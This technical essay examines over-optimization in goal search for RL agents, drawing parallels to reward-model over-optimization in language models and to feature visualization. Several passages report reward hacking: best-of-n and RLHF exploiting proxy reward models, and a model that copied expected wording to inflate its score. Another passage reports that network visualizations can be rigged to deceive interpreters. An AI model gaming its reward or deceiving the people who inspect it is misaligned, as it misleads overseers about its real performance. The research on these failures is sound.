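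At its chosen settings, the method succeeded 61% of the time on average across 18 navigation and manipulation tasks, compared with 36% for *HIQL*. Dropping the value comparison cannot fully explain this gain. In the giant maze, *HIQL* succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 15% for a simple network that imitated recorded future states and 44% for the generative model without extra guidance. The generative model outperformed *HIQL* only when it was guided toward the goal, succeeding 69% of the time, so this guidance was essential.

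Improving the value function is also a strong alternative. OTA, a variant of *HIQL* that trains a separate value function for the manager's long-range choices, averaged 51% on the same tasks. In some of the largest mazes, it beat the generator, which had no value function designed for long distances, by 81% to 66% with a simulated humanoid and 69% to 43% with a point-like agent. Plain *HIQL* scored 5% in both.

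The generative planner has other limits. Its worker still learns from a value function, so errors over short distances remain. Generating full states was also harder than generating positions alone. In the giant maze, success rose from 69% to 77% when the goals and subgoals were two coordinates. The method also cannot separate the results of the agent's actions from chance in the recordings. In a maze with random teleporters, the state recorded 25 steps later may have depended on where a teleporter sent the agent. When the recordings came from aimless wandering in that maze, the method averaged 21%, below *HIQL*'s 27%, although results varied widely between runs.

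### What a tight constraint excludes

A constraint that excludes nonsensical goals can also exclude goals the agent needs. If the agent has never visited the gap in the maze, random sampling from its memory will never produce the gap as a candidate at any temperature, even if the value function rates the gap correctly. An evaluator can also wrongly reject a distant goal that is reachable, and Zhao and colleagues note that the agent may then choose a riskier one.

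In the guidance experiment, keeping too cautiously to familiar subgoals reduced success. At ω = 1, nearly all subgoals were valid and the agent reached more of them than at any other setting, but too few led toward the final goal, and success was well below its peak.

Missing data is a harder problem. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the recordings from a large maze, the generative planner's success rate fell from 92% to 53%, and *HIQL*'s fell from 88% to 19%. The smaller set still covered 85% of the positions in the full set, but this was evidently not enough, and it contained fewer examples of how to move between them.

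The results were mixed when the recordings contained only short pieces of each route. In a large maze with the four-legged robot, *HIQL* did better than the generative planner (64% against 52%), probably because value learning can pass information from one recording to another. In a giant maze with the humanoid, the generative planner reached 35% and *HIQL* 2%.

Applying the constraint to each step rather than to the whole sequence loosens it. The conditional generator of Fang and colleagues only has to propose states that resemble those that follow the current state in the recordings. The planner can then combine familiar steps into a sequence that no recording contains, as it did when the robot moved the can and opened the drawer behind it.

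The robot also practiced with the planned subgoals, which added new outcomes to its data. After 10,000 steps of practice, success rose from 12.5% to 62.5% on the first task, from 75% to 100% on the second, and from 25% to 50% on the third. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that each comes from only about eight trials. When the subgoals came from an earlier planner that often generated noisy images, practice raised success on one task and lowered it on the other two.

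Practice lets an agent discover whether an unfamiliar goal is reachable, but the agent has to attempt it. Early on, the real robot often strayed from its subgoals or collided with its surroundings.

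## The same failure in reward models for language models

The best-measured case of over-optimization comes from language models. A reward model is a network that predicts how much people will like a response to a prompt. To train one, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and adjust the network until it tends to score the preferred response higher. Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training uses the score as the reward and changes the language model's weights so that it writes higher-scoring responses.

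Each part has a counterpart in goal search:

| Language model | Goal search |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Current state s |
| Response | Goal g |
| Reward model's score | Predicted value V(s, g) |
| People's judgment of the response | True value |
| Reference model (the language model before optimization) | Prior over goals |
| Best-of-n sampling | Drawing n goals from the prior and keeping the highest-scoring one |
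| Reinforcement learning against the score | Training a manager network to output high-scoring goals |

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring what people think of responses as they are optimized further would take a huge number of human judgments. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

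They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Best-of-n has a simple formula for this divergence. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u is below x only if all n responses are below x, which has probability xⁿ, so the density of u is n · u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the result is

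KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, it is only about 10.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gold score R, measured relative to the reference model's average:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), although its formula fails very close to the reference model.

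Suppose that α = 1 and that best-of-n peaks at n = 1,000, where d = √5.9 = 2.43. The gold score is then 1.22 at the peak and 1.11 at n = 60,000. The gain falls to zero only at about 24 nats, which would take about 50 billion samples. With these made-up constants, sampling too many responses wastes a lot of computation long before it does worse than not optimizing. Reinforcement learning can move much farther from the reference model because each update starts from the result of the last.

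The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence.

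Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Noise alone cannot easily explain it, because harder selection still produces better responses when errors are independent and normally distributed. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

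A penalty on KL divergence did not solve the problem in their experiments. It kept reinforcement learning closer to the reference model, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

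### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also appears when outputs are checked against known answers rather than scored by another model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy kept improving with n when the paper applied pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that lowers an option's score when the estimate is uncertain.

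Later work also showed that an imperfect reward model does not have to produce this curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four possibilities as optimization increases: the true reward keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. The paper presents a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n and similar methods.

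The theorem is too general as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose responses between the 40th and 80th percentiles of the proxy's ranking have a true reward of 1, as do those in the top 0.1%, and all others have a true reward of 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.48 for n = 2, 0.05 for n = 50 and 0.99 for n = 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy's ranking rises. Without that condition, an engineer who finds a peak can't be sure it is the highest one.

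Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose how hard to optimize. Their algorithm uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the n at which the true reward stops rising. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). In one test, the proxy matched the true reward except on the top 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With a well-chosen λ, the softer method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. The algorithm needs some true scores, which are easier to get when a slow but trusted judge is available.

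The 2022 study found no clear formula for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the peak. They assume that gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL divergence of at most K, they show that the average gain in gold score cannot exceed

K/t + tσ²/2

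for any positive t. The value of t that makes this bound smallest is √(2K)/σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). This explains why the gold score rises with the square root of KL at first. At 5.9 nats the limit is 3.4σ, and a perfect judge choosing the best of 1,000 responses would gain 3.2σ, so best-of-n comes close to it.

The amount of training data also limits the gain. With M comparisons, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly as ln(pM). Taken literally, this means that ten times as much data supports a budget about 2.3 nats larger, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. They also construct sets of comparisons and proxies for which the optimized model's gain is within a constant factor of the smaller of the two limits.

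The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, growth with ln M explained 99.0%, and growth with √M explained 80.3%, so the first two fit almost equally well. The theory explains why the gold score rises and where it should level off, but not why it sometimes falls.

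Other remedies resemble those for goal search. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reviews several, including ensembles of reward models, which reduce over-optimization in some conditions, and a method that estimates the tail of the score distribution to decide how cautiously to select. It also cites a finding that reward models for individual reasoning steps can give high scores to fluent but corrupted steps.

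Searching over prompts can also cause over-optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording, and its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### What carries over to goal search

Best-of-n sampling and maximizing over subgoals both select for errors in the learned model. One overrated response can win best-of-n, just as one overrated subgoal can distort the maximum. Zhou and colleagues call planning "fundamentally adversarial" because a strong optimizer will exploit any flaws in a learned model unless something keeps it away from them.

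When training penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, the optimal language model also has the same exponential form as the subgoal distribution of Chane-Sane and colleagues, except that the reference model replaces the distribution of visited states.

The KL formula for best-of-n applies directly to a planner that draws one batch of goals from its prior and keeps the best, but not to the cross-entropy method, which can move much farther from the prior with the same number of candidates. If each new distribution exactly matched the top 5% of the last one, every round would add ln 20, or about 3 nats, for a total of about 45 after the 15 rounds that LEAP used. Best-of-n would need about 10²⁰ samples to reach that total, while LEAP scored only 15,000 chains. The real figure will differ, because LEAP fits a bell curve to the best candidates and penalizes unlikely vectors. But the comparison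 suggests that the gentle decline seen with best-of-n could understate the risk for planners that refine their candidates over many rounds.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reachability prediction is easier to check than a reward model's prediction, because an engineer can test it by running the agent with that goal. A reward model predicts a human judgment, which is expensive to collect and may itself be mistaken. Gao and colleagues note that their gold model leaves out this second problem, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

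Being able to test predictions also makes them easier to correct. Under simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning curve implies that retraining the reward model on fresh labels in k stages raises the final gold score by β · d · ln k. A goal-conditioned agent gets fresh labels whenever it pursues a goal, without asking anyone. Testing can still be risky, since a robot can damage something or go through a door that locks behind it. Running the agent also tests only whether it reaches the goal. If a planner maximizes worth and the task's reward comes from a learned model, the reward part has the same problem as any reward model.

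A reward model's error affects only which response the user receives, because the response is the final output. The planner instead gives the winning goal to the policy as an instruction, and the policy is another network with its own gaps in training. If the winner is the maze image with all 13 open squares white, the value function overrates it, and training has not determined what the policy will do with it. The agent might stand still, wander, or happen to move in a useful direction.

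The true value of an off-manifold goal therefore depends on two networks. Improving the value function alone would stop the planner from choosing such a goal, but it would not make the policy's behavior under that goal more predictable. A meaningless goal can also have a good result if it happens to trigger the right actions. A reward model's mistakes have no close equivalent, because no second network has to act on the language model's response.

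The errors also last for different lengths of time. A planner usually searches for a goal, uses it for a while and discards it, leaving the weights of both networks unchanged. Reinforcement learning against a reward model changes the language model's weights, so any flaw it exploits can affect every later response. Most goal search is therefore closer to best-of-n, which also leaves the weights unchanged. Hierarchical agents that train a manager to output goals are closer to the reinforcement learning case.

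A bad plan is temporary, so the agent can often recover by planning again. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied an agent that has to pass through a door between two rooms. Its first plan solved 54% of the problems, and planning once more after carrying out the first plan raised the total to 88%. But replanning does not correct the model, so the planner can repeat its mistake if the same false prediction favors a bad plan from the new state.

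### The missing measurement

A literature search found no study that plots the predicted and achieved value of goals as the search over goals gets stronger. LEAP's test of different penalty weights comes closest. It reports both predicted values and the agent's performance, but it varied how closely the search had to follow the prior rather than the amount of search.

Tian and colleagues made almost exactly this plot for a search over actions with a fixed goal. They planned with the cross-entropy method and a learned world model, saved the plan after every round, and ran each one from the starting state. On 148 versions of the two-room task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost reached a minimum early and then rose.

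They also measured how often a planner solved a problem in some round but ended with a plan that failed. In this task, that happened to 52% of the problems the planner had solved. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems, and the other six lost at most 8%. The model's predictions were almost useless for telling which plans would fail. On the two-room task, the predicted cost did no better than chance.

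Much of the damage there came from one mistake in the training data. The recorded positions moved only half as far per action as the images showed, and the planner exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The original model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so ordinary testing would have missed the flaw.

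Two other studies are partly comparable. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) scores action sequences with a goal-conditioned value function. Averaged over 30 datasets, its agent succeeded 28% of the time without search. The cross-entropy method lowered this to 10% when it searched over raw actions, but raised it to 40% when it searched over the random inputs of a policy trained to stay close to the data. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradient ascent on DNA sequences steadily raised the score from the network it was optimizing, while the score from a separate model used as ground truth rose sharply and then dropped.

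A better search does not always have this effect. Jia and colleagues improved the cross-entropy method without scoring more candidates, partly by keeping good candidates from one round to the next. On the block-pushing task PushT, successes rose from 62 to 71 out of 96 with one world model and from 68 to 78 with another.

The missing experiment for goals could use an existing agent such as LEAP, with its networks frozen. A search for the most reachable goal would be a poor test, since the agent's current position is already a perfect answer. The planner should instead look for a subgoal on the way to a fixed final goal. For one starting state, the procedure would be:

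1. Draw 10,000 subgoals from the prior and record the predicted value of each.
2. For each subgoal, reset the simulator to the starting state and let the policy pursue the subgoal and then the final goal, within the step budgets that the prediction assumes.
3. Record how far the agent ends up from the final goal. This distance has a clear meaning even if the subgoal is a nonsense image.
4. Compute the average predicted and achieved results for the best of n subgoals, for every n up to 10,000.

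The last step needs no further runs. If the subgoals are sorted from lowest to highest predicted value, the probability that the i-th has the highest predicted value in a random sample of n is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(10,000, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gao and colleagues used a similar estimator for responses. With 25 steps for each leg, the procedure takes 500,000 simulated steps per starting state.

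A second part of the experiment would run the cross-entropy method from the same starting states and carry out its best subgoal after every round, as Tian and colleagues did with actions. Repeating this with pixels, learned vectors and recorded states as the search space would show how much each constraint delays or prevents a decline in the achieved result. If the predicted value rises while the achieved result gets worse, the search is over-optimizing. If the predicted value never rises much in a pixel search, the search is too weak, a possibility that LEAP's published results leave open.

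Replacing each winning subgoal with the most similar recorded state and running the policy again would help separate the value function's errors from the policy's. If the agent then succeeds, the original subgoal was in a useful place but in a form the policy could not follow. If the agent still fails, the value function probably favored the wrong place.

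## The same search in feature visualization

Researchers optimized the inputs of image classifiers years before planners searched over goals. Feature visualization tries to show what a chosen part of a network responds to. A classifier contains thousands of units, and each outputs a number, called its activation, for any image. To visualize a unit, a researcher starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the repeated step as

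x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) the activation and η the step size. The procedure is also called activation maximization.

If x is a goal image and f is V(s, ·), this is gradient ascent on the goal input. Feature visualization maximizes a different output, and researchers use the resulting image to learn about the network, whereas a planner needs a goal that works.

The closest counterpart of an overrated goal is a meaningless image that the network classifies with high confidence. If the network classifies it as a lion, that confidence is wrong because the image does not show one. A hidden unit's activation has no true value to compare it with, so it cannot be too high. An image optimized to maximize the activation fails only if it misleads people about how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

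### Confident scores for meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such images with two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs in 1,000 classes. They mostly used an evolutionary search, which changes images at random and keeps the best one found for each class. Like the cross-entropy method, it needs only the network's outputs. Within 50 rounds, every run on the digit classifier found images that looked like static but that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

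The photo classifier was harder to fool by changing individual pixels. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was only 22%, although 45 classes had images above 99%. When the researchers instead evolved formulas that compute a pixel's color from its position, which produces regular patterns, the median reached 88% in 5,000 rounds. Gradient ascent on the pixels also found mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. A search without gradients can therefore miss high-scoring images, which is one possible explanation for LEAP's poor pixel-space subgoals.

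Many of the patterned images contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The researchers' main explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates one class from another. The region of image space it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region real photographs occupy, and the classifier gives a high score to any image deep inside the assigned region, however strange the image looks.

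They also tried two defenses that resemble those for value functions. They first averaged the confidence of three networks with different architectures, but the search still found images with an average of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. They then retrained the classifier with the fooling images as an extra class. This cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12% for the photo classifier, but it did not help the digit classifier even after 15 rounds. They suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained photo classifier also recognized most patterned images from another source, so it had learned their general look. A search that produces images with a different look might still fool it.

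### What each remedy does

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, write that plain gradient ascent usually produces high-frequency noise, patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. They do not fully understand the cause, but they think an important part is that many networks skip positions as they scan an image. Suppose a filter covers three pixels and moves two pixels at a time. Every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others under one. If the filter's weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at every second pixel, so the first steps already produce stripes. In two dimensions, the same effect creates a checkerboard.

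**Smoothness penalties** lower an image's score when neighboring pixels differ. The most common one, total variation, adds up the sizes of those differences. In a row of eight pixels, alternating black and white gives a total of 7, while a black half next to a white half gives 1. The penalty therefore falls mainly on noise, but it also discourages real edges. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect and the same drawback.

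**Random shifts** move the image before each step, so the optimization favors patterns that work in many positions. A shift of one pixel misaligns stripes that match the network's grid, but a dog's ear still looks like an ear after the shift. Olah and his co-authors shifted images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again.

**A better-conditioned basis** describes the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. In photographs, broad waves carry much more energy than fine ones. The researchers rescale the waves to equal energy, so a step of a given size changes broad shapes more than fine detail. They also remove the correlations between colors. The highest-scoring images stay the same, but the search takes a different path. The researchers could not tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also leads it to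 different local peaks.

**A learned generator** restricts the search to images that another network can draw. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016), the generator G turns a code y into a realistic image, and the search looks for the code that maximizes

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

The researchers used a small penalty weight, λ = 0.005, and limited each number in the code to a range based on real images. LEAP's search over latent vectors has almost the same design. The search produced coherent objects when the code summarized the whole image, but repeated fragments when it described small patches separately.

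Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was, so they chose their settings by looking at the images.

### How much of the image comes from the prior

Without any of these constraints, the search finds noise from which a researcher learns little about ordinary behavior. A strong constraint makes the image look natural, but it may then be unclear which parts the unit responds to and which parts the prior added. For example, if a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may or may not matter. Grass in an image made from scratch is better evidence that it does, but a generator trained on photographs may add grass under lawn mowers whether or not the unit responds to it.

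A planner can accept a strong prior more easily because it only needs a valid goal that works. The dilemma matters most to someone who studies the highest-scoring goal to find out what the value function has learned.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their generator contributed to the images. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters for the first classifier, swapped color channels for the second and blurred details for the third. The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, yet the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and blur. Using the generator as a prior therefore did not hide these properties, but it may hide others, since the generator drew faces badly and its images got worse for networks unlike the one it had learned from.

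Even a hand-designed penalty contains a prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximizing f(x) − λR(x), where R is the penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(−λR(x)) · exp(f(x)).

The first factor acts as the prior. When R is total variation, this prior assigns higher probability to smooth images, so some of the smoothness in the result comes from the penalty.

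They add that the most probable image can look unlike typical images. For example, if every pixel varies independently around medium gray, the most probable image is plain gray, but a random draw almost always looks like static. A search for the maximum can therefore return an atypical image even when the prior is accurate. Sampling from the distribution avoids this problem.

### Visualizing reinforcement-learning agents

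The method has worked less well on agents than on photo classifiers. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid saws and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is for the coin, so the agent's value function predicts the discounted chance of reaching it, much like V(s, g) with a fixed goal.

Gradient ascent on the agent's hidden units produced "featureless clouds of color" beyond the first layer. The researchers tried maximizing other quantities, penalizing extreme colors, and using larger and smaller random shifts. They also retrained the agent with more varied graphics and with added noise. None of this noticeably improved the images.

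Searching real game frames for strong activations worked much better. The units in one layer, or weighted combinations of them, responded to coins, saws, enemies and the edges of platforms. To check this, the researchers changed the network's weights to remove the saw feature. The agent then died on a saw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The network therefore did contain a meaningful feature for saws.

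Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. An agent can recognize objects from small groups of pixels, a shortcut that works on game frames but gives unpredictable results on all other images. The same could be true of a goal-conditioned value function trained on images of one room or one robot. The network also made small, brief mistakes on real frames. A yellow-brown curve in the background, which it apparently mistook for a coin, raised the predicted value from 95% to 98% for one step.

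In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) had also found that gradient ascent on pixels failed for agents that play Atari games, even with the usual penalties and random shifts. They therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames from each agent's play and searched over its codes of 100 numbers. An ordinary autoencoder tends to leave out small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they gave more weight during training to pixels that influenced the agent's choice of action and penalized reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs.

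They tested the generator by letting agents play from its reconstructions instead of the real frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with either, compared with −8 when it played from an ordinary autoencoder's images. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31, so the reconstructions lacked details the agent needed.

The search can maximize any function of the agent's Q-values, which predict the future reward for each action. Depending on the function, it can look for states where even the best action has a low value, where even the worst action has a high value, or where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value.

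In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers searched for states that gave each action a high value. For every action, many of the resulting images showed an almost empty oxygen supply, although only moving up could save the submarine. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and they confirmed in test games that it died mainly from suffocation.

The researchers trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, then generated states in which the agent expected low reward. The images showed cars and red lights but no imminent collisions with people. This suggested that the agent had not learned to avoid hitting pedestrians, and when the researchers added distracted ones, it ran them over. The missing collisions are still weak evidence on their own, because the generator had probably also been trained on few or no such scenes.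 It might not have produced one even if the agent had learned to expect low reward from it.

### Tests of reliability

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether visualizations help people predict a network's behavior. Participants saw example images that strongly or weakly activated part of a photo classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized images and 92% of the time when they were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered several seconds faster with real photographs.

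Optimized images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs found by a simple search through the dataset. The test favored real photographs, since the two new images were also photographs. It was also easy, because the researchers chose the new images from the photographs with the highest and lowest activations.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations depict anything. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimized. For photographs, the circuit passes on the response of the original unit, such as one for feathers. For optimized images, it passes on the response of a different unit, such as one for donuts, so visualizing the feather unit produces a donut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced accuracy on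 photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no detector. Optimized images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added filters that output zero unless the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

They also tested an unmodified network. For each class, they compared the activations produced by its visualization with those produced by real photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. The visualizations' scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A visualization of a cat can therefore produce the "cat" output through largely different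 internal activity than a photograph of a cat does.

In the same work, Geirhos and colleagues prove a result that explains why a maximum reveals so little. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest outputs and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every input is never wrong by more than half the range, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the function is known to be a neural network. In the maze, if all we know is that V is 1 at S and 0 at its lowest-scoring goal, the value of G could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The result concerns only guaranteed error, so it is compatible with people predicting activations correctly 82% of the time.

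Another approach is to change the network rather than the search. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Tiny pixel patterns then have less influence on the output, so gradient ascent has to make larger and more visible changes. In photo classifiers, this generally produces more recognizable optimized images, even without a strong prior. But the images show what the retrained network responds to, which may differ from what the original responded to.

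It is less clear whether adversarial training would help with agents. Hilton and his co-authors tried it briefly on CoinRun and saw no noticeable improvement. Agrawal and colleagues did improve planning with similar retraining, which suggests that the approach can reduce exploitable errors even if the optimized inputs don't become recognizable.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

The older techniques are still in use, often on new targets. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active parts so that each is more likely to represent one concept. The optimization starts from noise and uses a total variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values, and random transformations. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimizes images to raise the predicted response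 of chosen parts of the human visual cortex, using networks fitted to brain scans.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each wave in the image and optimizes only the waves' positions. The paper states that this keeps the image within the distribution of natural images, but a direct test in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The test generated an image for each class and gave it back to the same classifier. Across five classifiers, MACO's images were assigned to the intended class only 9% to 66% of the time. The older wave-based method did no better overall, at 16% to 60%.

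A network can misclassify an image optimized for one of its own classes. One likely reason is that these methods usually maximize the raw score for a class without preventing another class's score from rising higher. Görgün and colleagues found that irrelevant features in the images led the networks to misclassify them.

Their own method, VITAL, takes real images that represent the class or strongly activate the unit, and records the distribution of activations they cause in several layers. It then optimizes a new image to produce a similar distribution, rather than to maximize the unit's activation. A fox's ear repeated 50 times would score badly, because real photographs do not cause so many strong ear responses. The networks classified 90% to nearly 100% of VITAL's images correctly, and 58 participants also found them easier to understand. Part of this success comes from the real images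 the method starts with, rather than from the network alone.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues replace the search for a maximum with sampling. They aim for images x with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · f(x)),

where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly to favor high activations. This has the same form as the subgoal distribution of Chane-Sane and colleagues, with β in place of 1/λ.

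They sample from it approximately with a diffusion model of images. At each diffusion step, the program predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation and nudges the image in that direction. They applied this to 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and set each method to reach similar activations. Four human raters scored how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The guided diffusion method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that searches over text prompts for an image generator.

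These ratings measure how clear the images are, not whether they help people predict the network's response to new images, which Borowski and colleagues tested. A stronger prior can make images clearer without making them more informative. The researchers themselves warn that a prior of natural images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the network's response.

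## What the highest-scoring goals reveal about an agent's values

Researchers could study an agent's highest-scoring goal to try to learn what the agent has learned to value, much as they study feature visualization images to understand a network. Whether this can work depends first on which score the search maximizes.

### Ability and preference

A reachability function predicts whether the agent can get to a goal, not whether it would choose to go there. Its scores can reflect practice as well as distance. Suppose training sets the top right corner as the goal a thousand times as often as the bottom right one. The agent will probably reach the top right more reliably, so an accurate V will be higher there than distance alone would suggest. The higher value would come from the choice of training goals, not from the agent's preference. Chain feasibility has the same limitation, because someone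 other than the agent supplies the final goal.

Only worth depends on the agent's preferences, and it also depends on distance. In the earlier maze with two coins, the large coin scores highest from S. If its reward were 1.2 instead of 10, its worth from S would be 0.79. The highest-scoring goal would then be the small coin next to S, worth 1, even though the network correctly values the large coin more.

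A prediction of reward also differs from a preference. If a planner chooses goals by maximizing worth, the scores drive what the agent does. But many agents use a value function only during training and act through a separate policy network, which may not choose actions that maximize the value function. A practical definition is that an agent values an outcome if its choices steer toward that outcome in many different situations.

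### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose the maze contains a single coin worth 10, in the top right corner. The worth function receives the positions of the agent and the coin, plus the goal as a 15-pixel image. Here are three networks that an engineer might end up with:

- **The coin network** trained on mazes with the coin in a different square each time. From S, it gives the top right corner the highest score, 6.56, because the coin is there. If the engineer moves the coin to the top left corner, three steps away, the highest-scoring goal moves there too and scores 8.1. The network has learned a real preference for coins.
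- **The corner network** trained only on mazes with the coin in the top right. "Coins are worth 10" and "this corner is worth 10" fit that data equally well, and the network learned the version about the corner. It also gives the corner 6.56, but it goes on doing so after the coin has moved, and the agent walks to an empty square.
- **The wall network** learned about coins correctly. But training left the weights of the lower wall pixel at their random initial values, which happen to give 9.5 to an image of the agent inside the wall. This image beats every real square. With different initial weights, the score might have been −2.

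In the original maze, the coin network and the corner network have the same highest-scoring goal and give it the same score, so nobody could tell them apart by studying that goal. The agent's attraction to the corner is real in one sense, because the agent acts on it consistently. It counts as a mistake only because the engineer wanted the agent to collect coins.

### Tests that can tell them apart

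The table shows what several tests would find for each network.

| Test | Coin network | Corner network | Wall network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from new random weights | Corner wins again | Corner wins again | Usually a different winner |
| Keep the search close to real states | Corner | Corner | Winner changes from wall to corner |
| Rank the 13 real squares | Corner first | Corner first | Corner first |
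| Send the agent to the winning goal | Finds the coin | Finds the coin | Never arrives |
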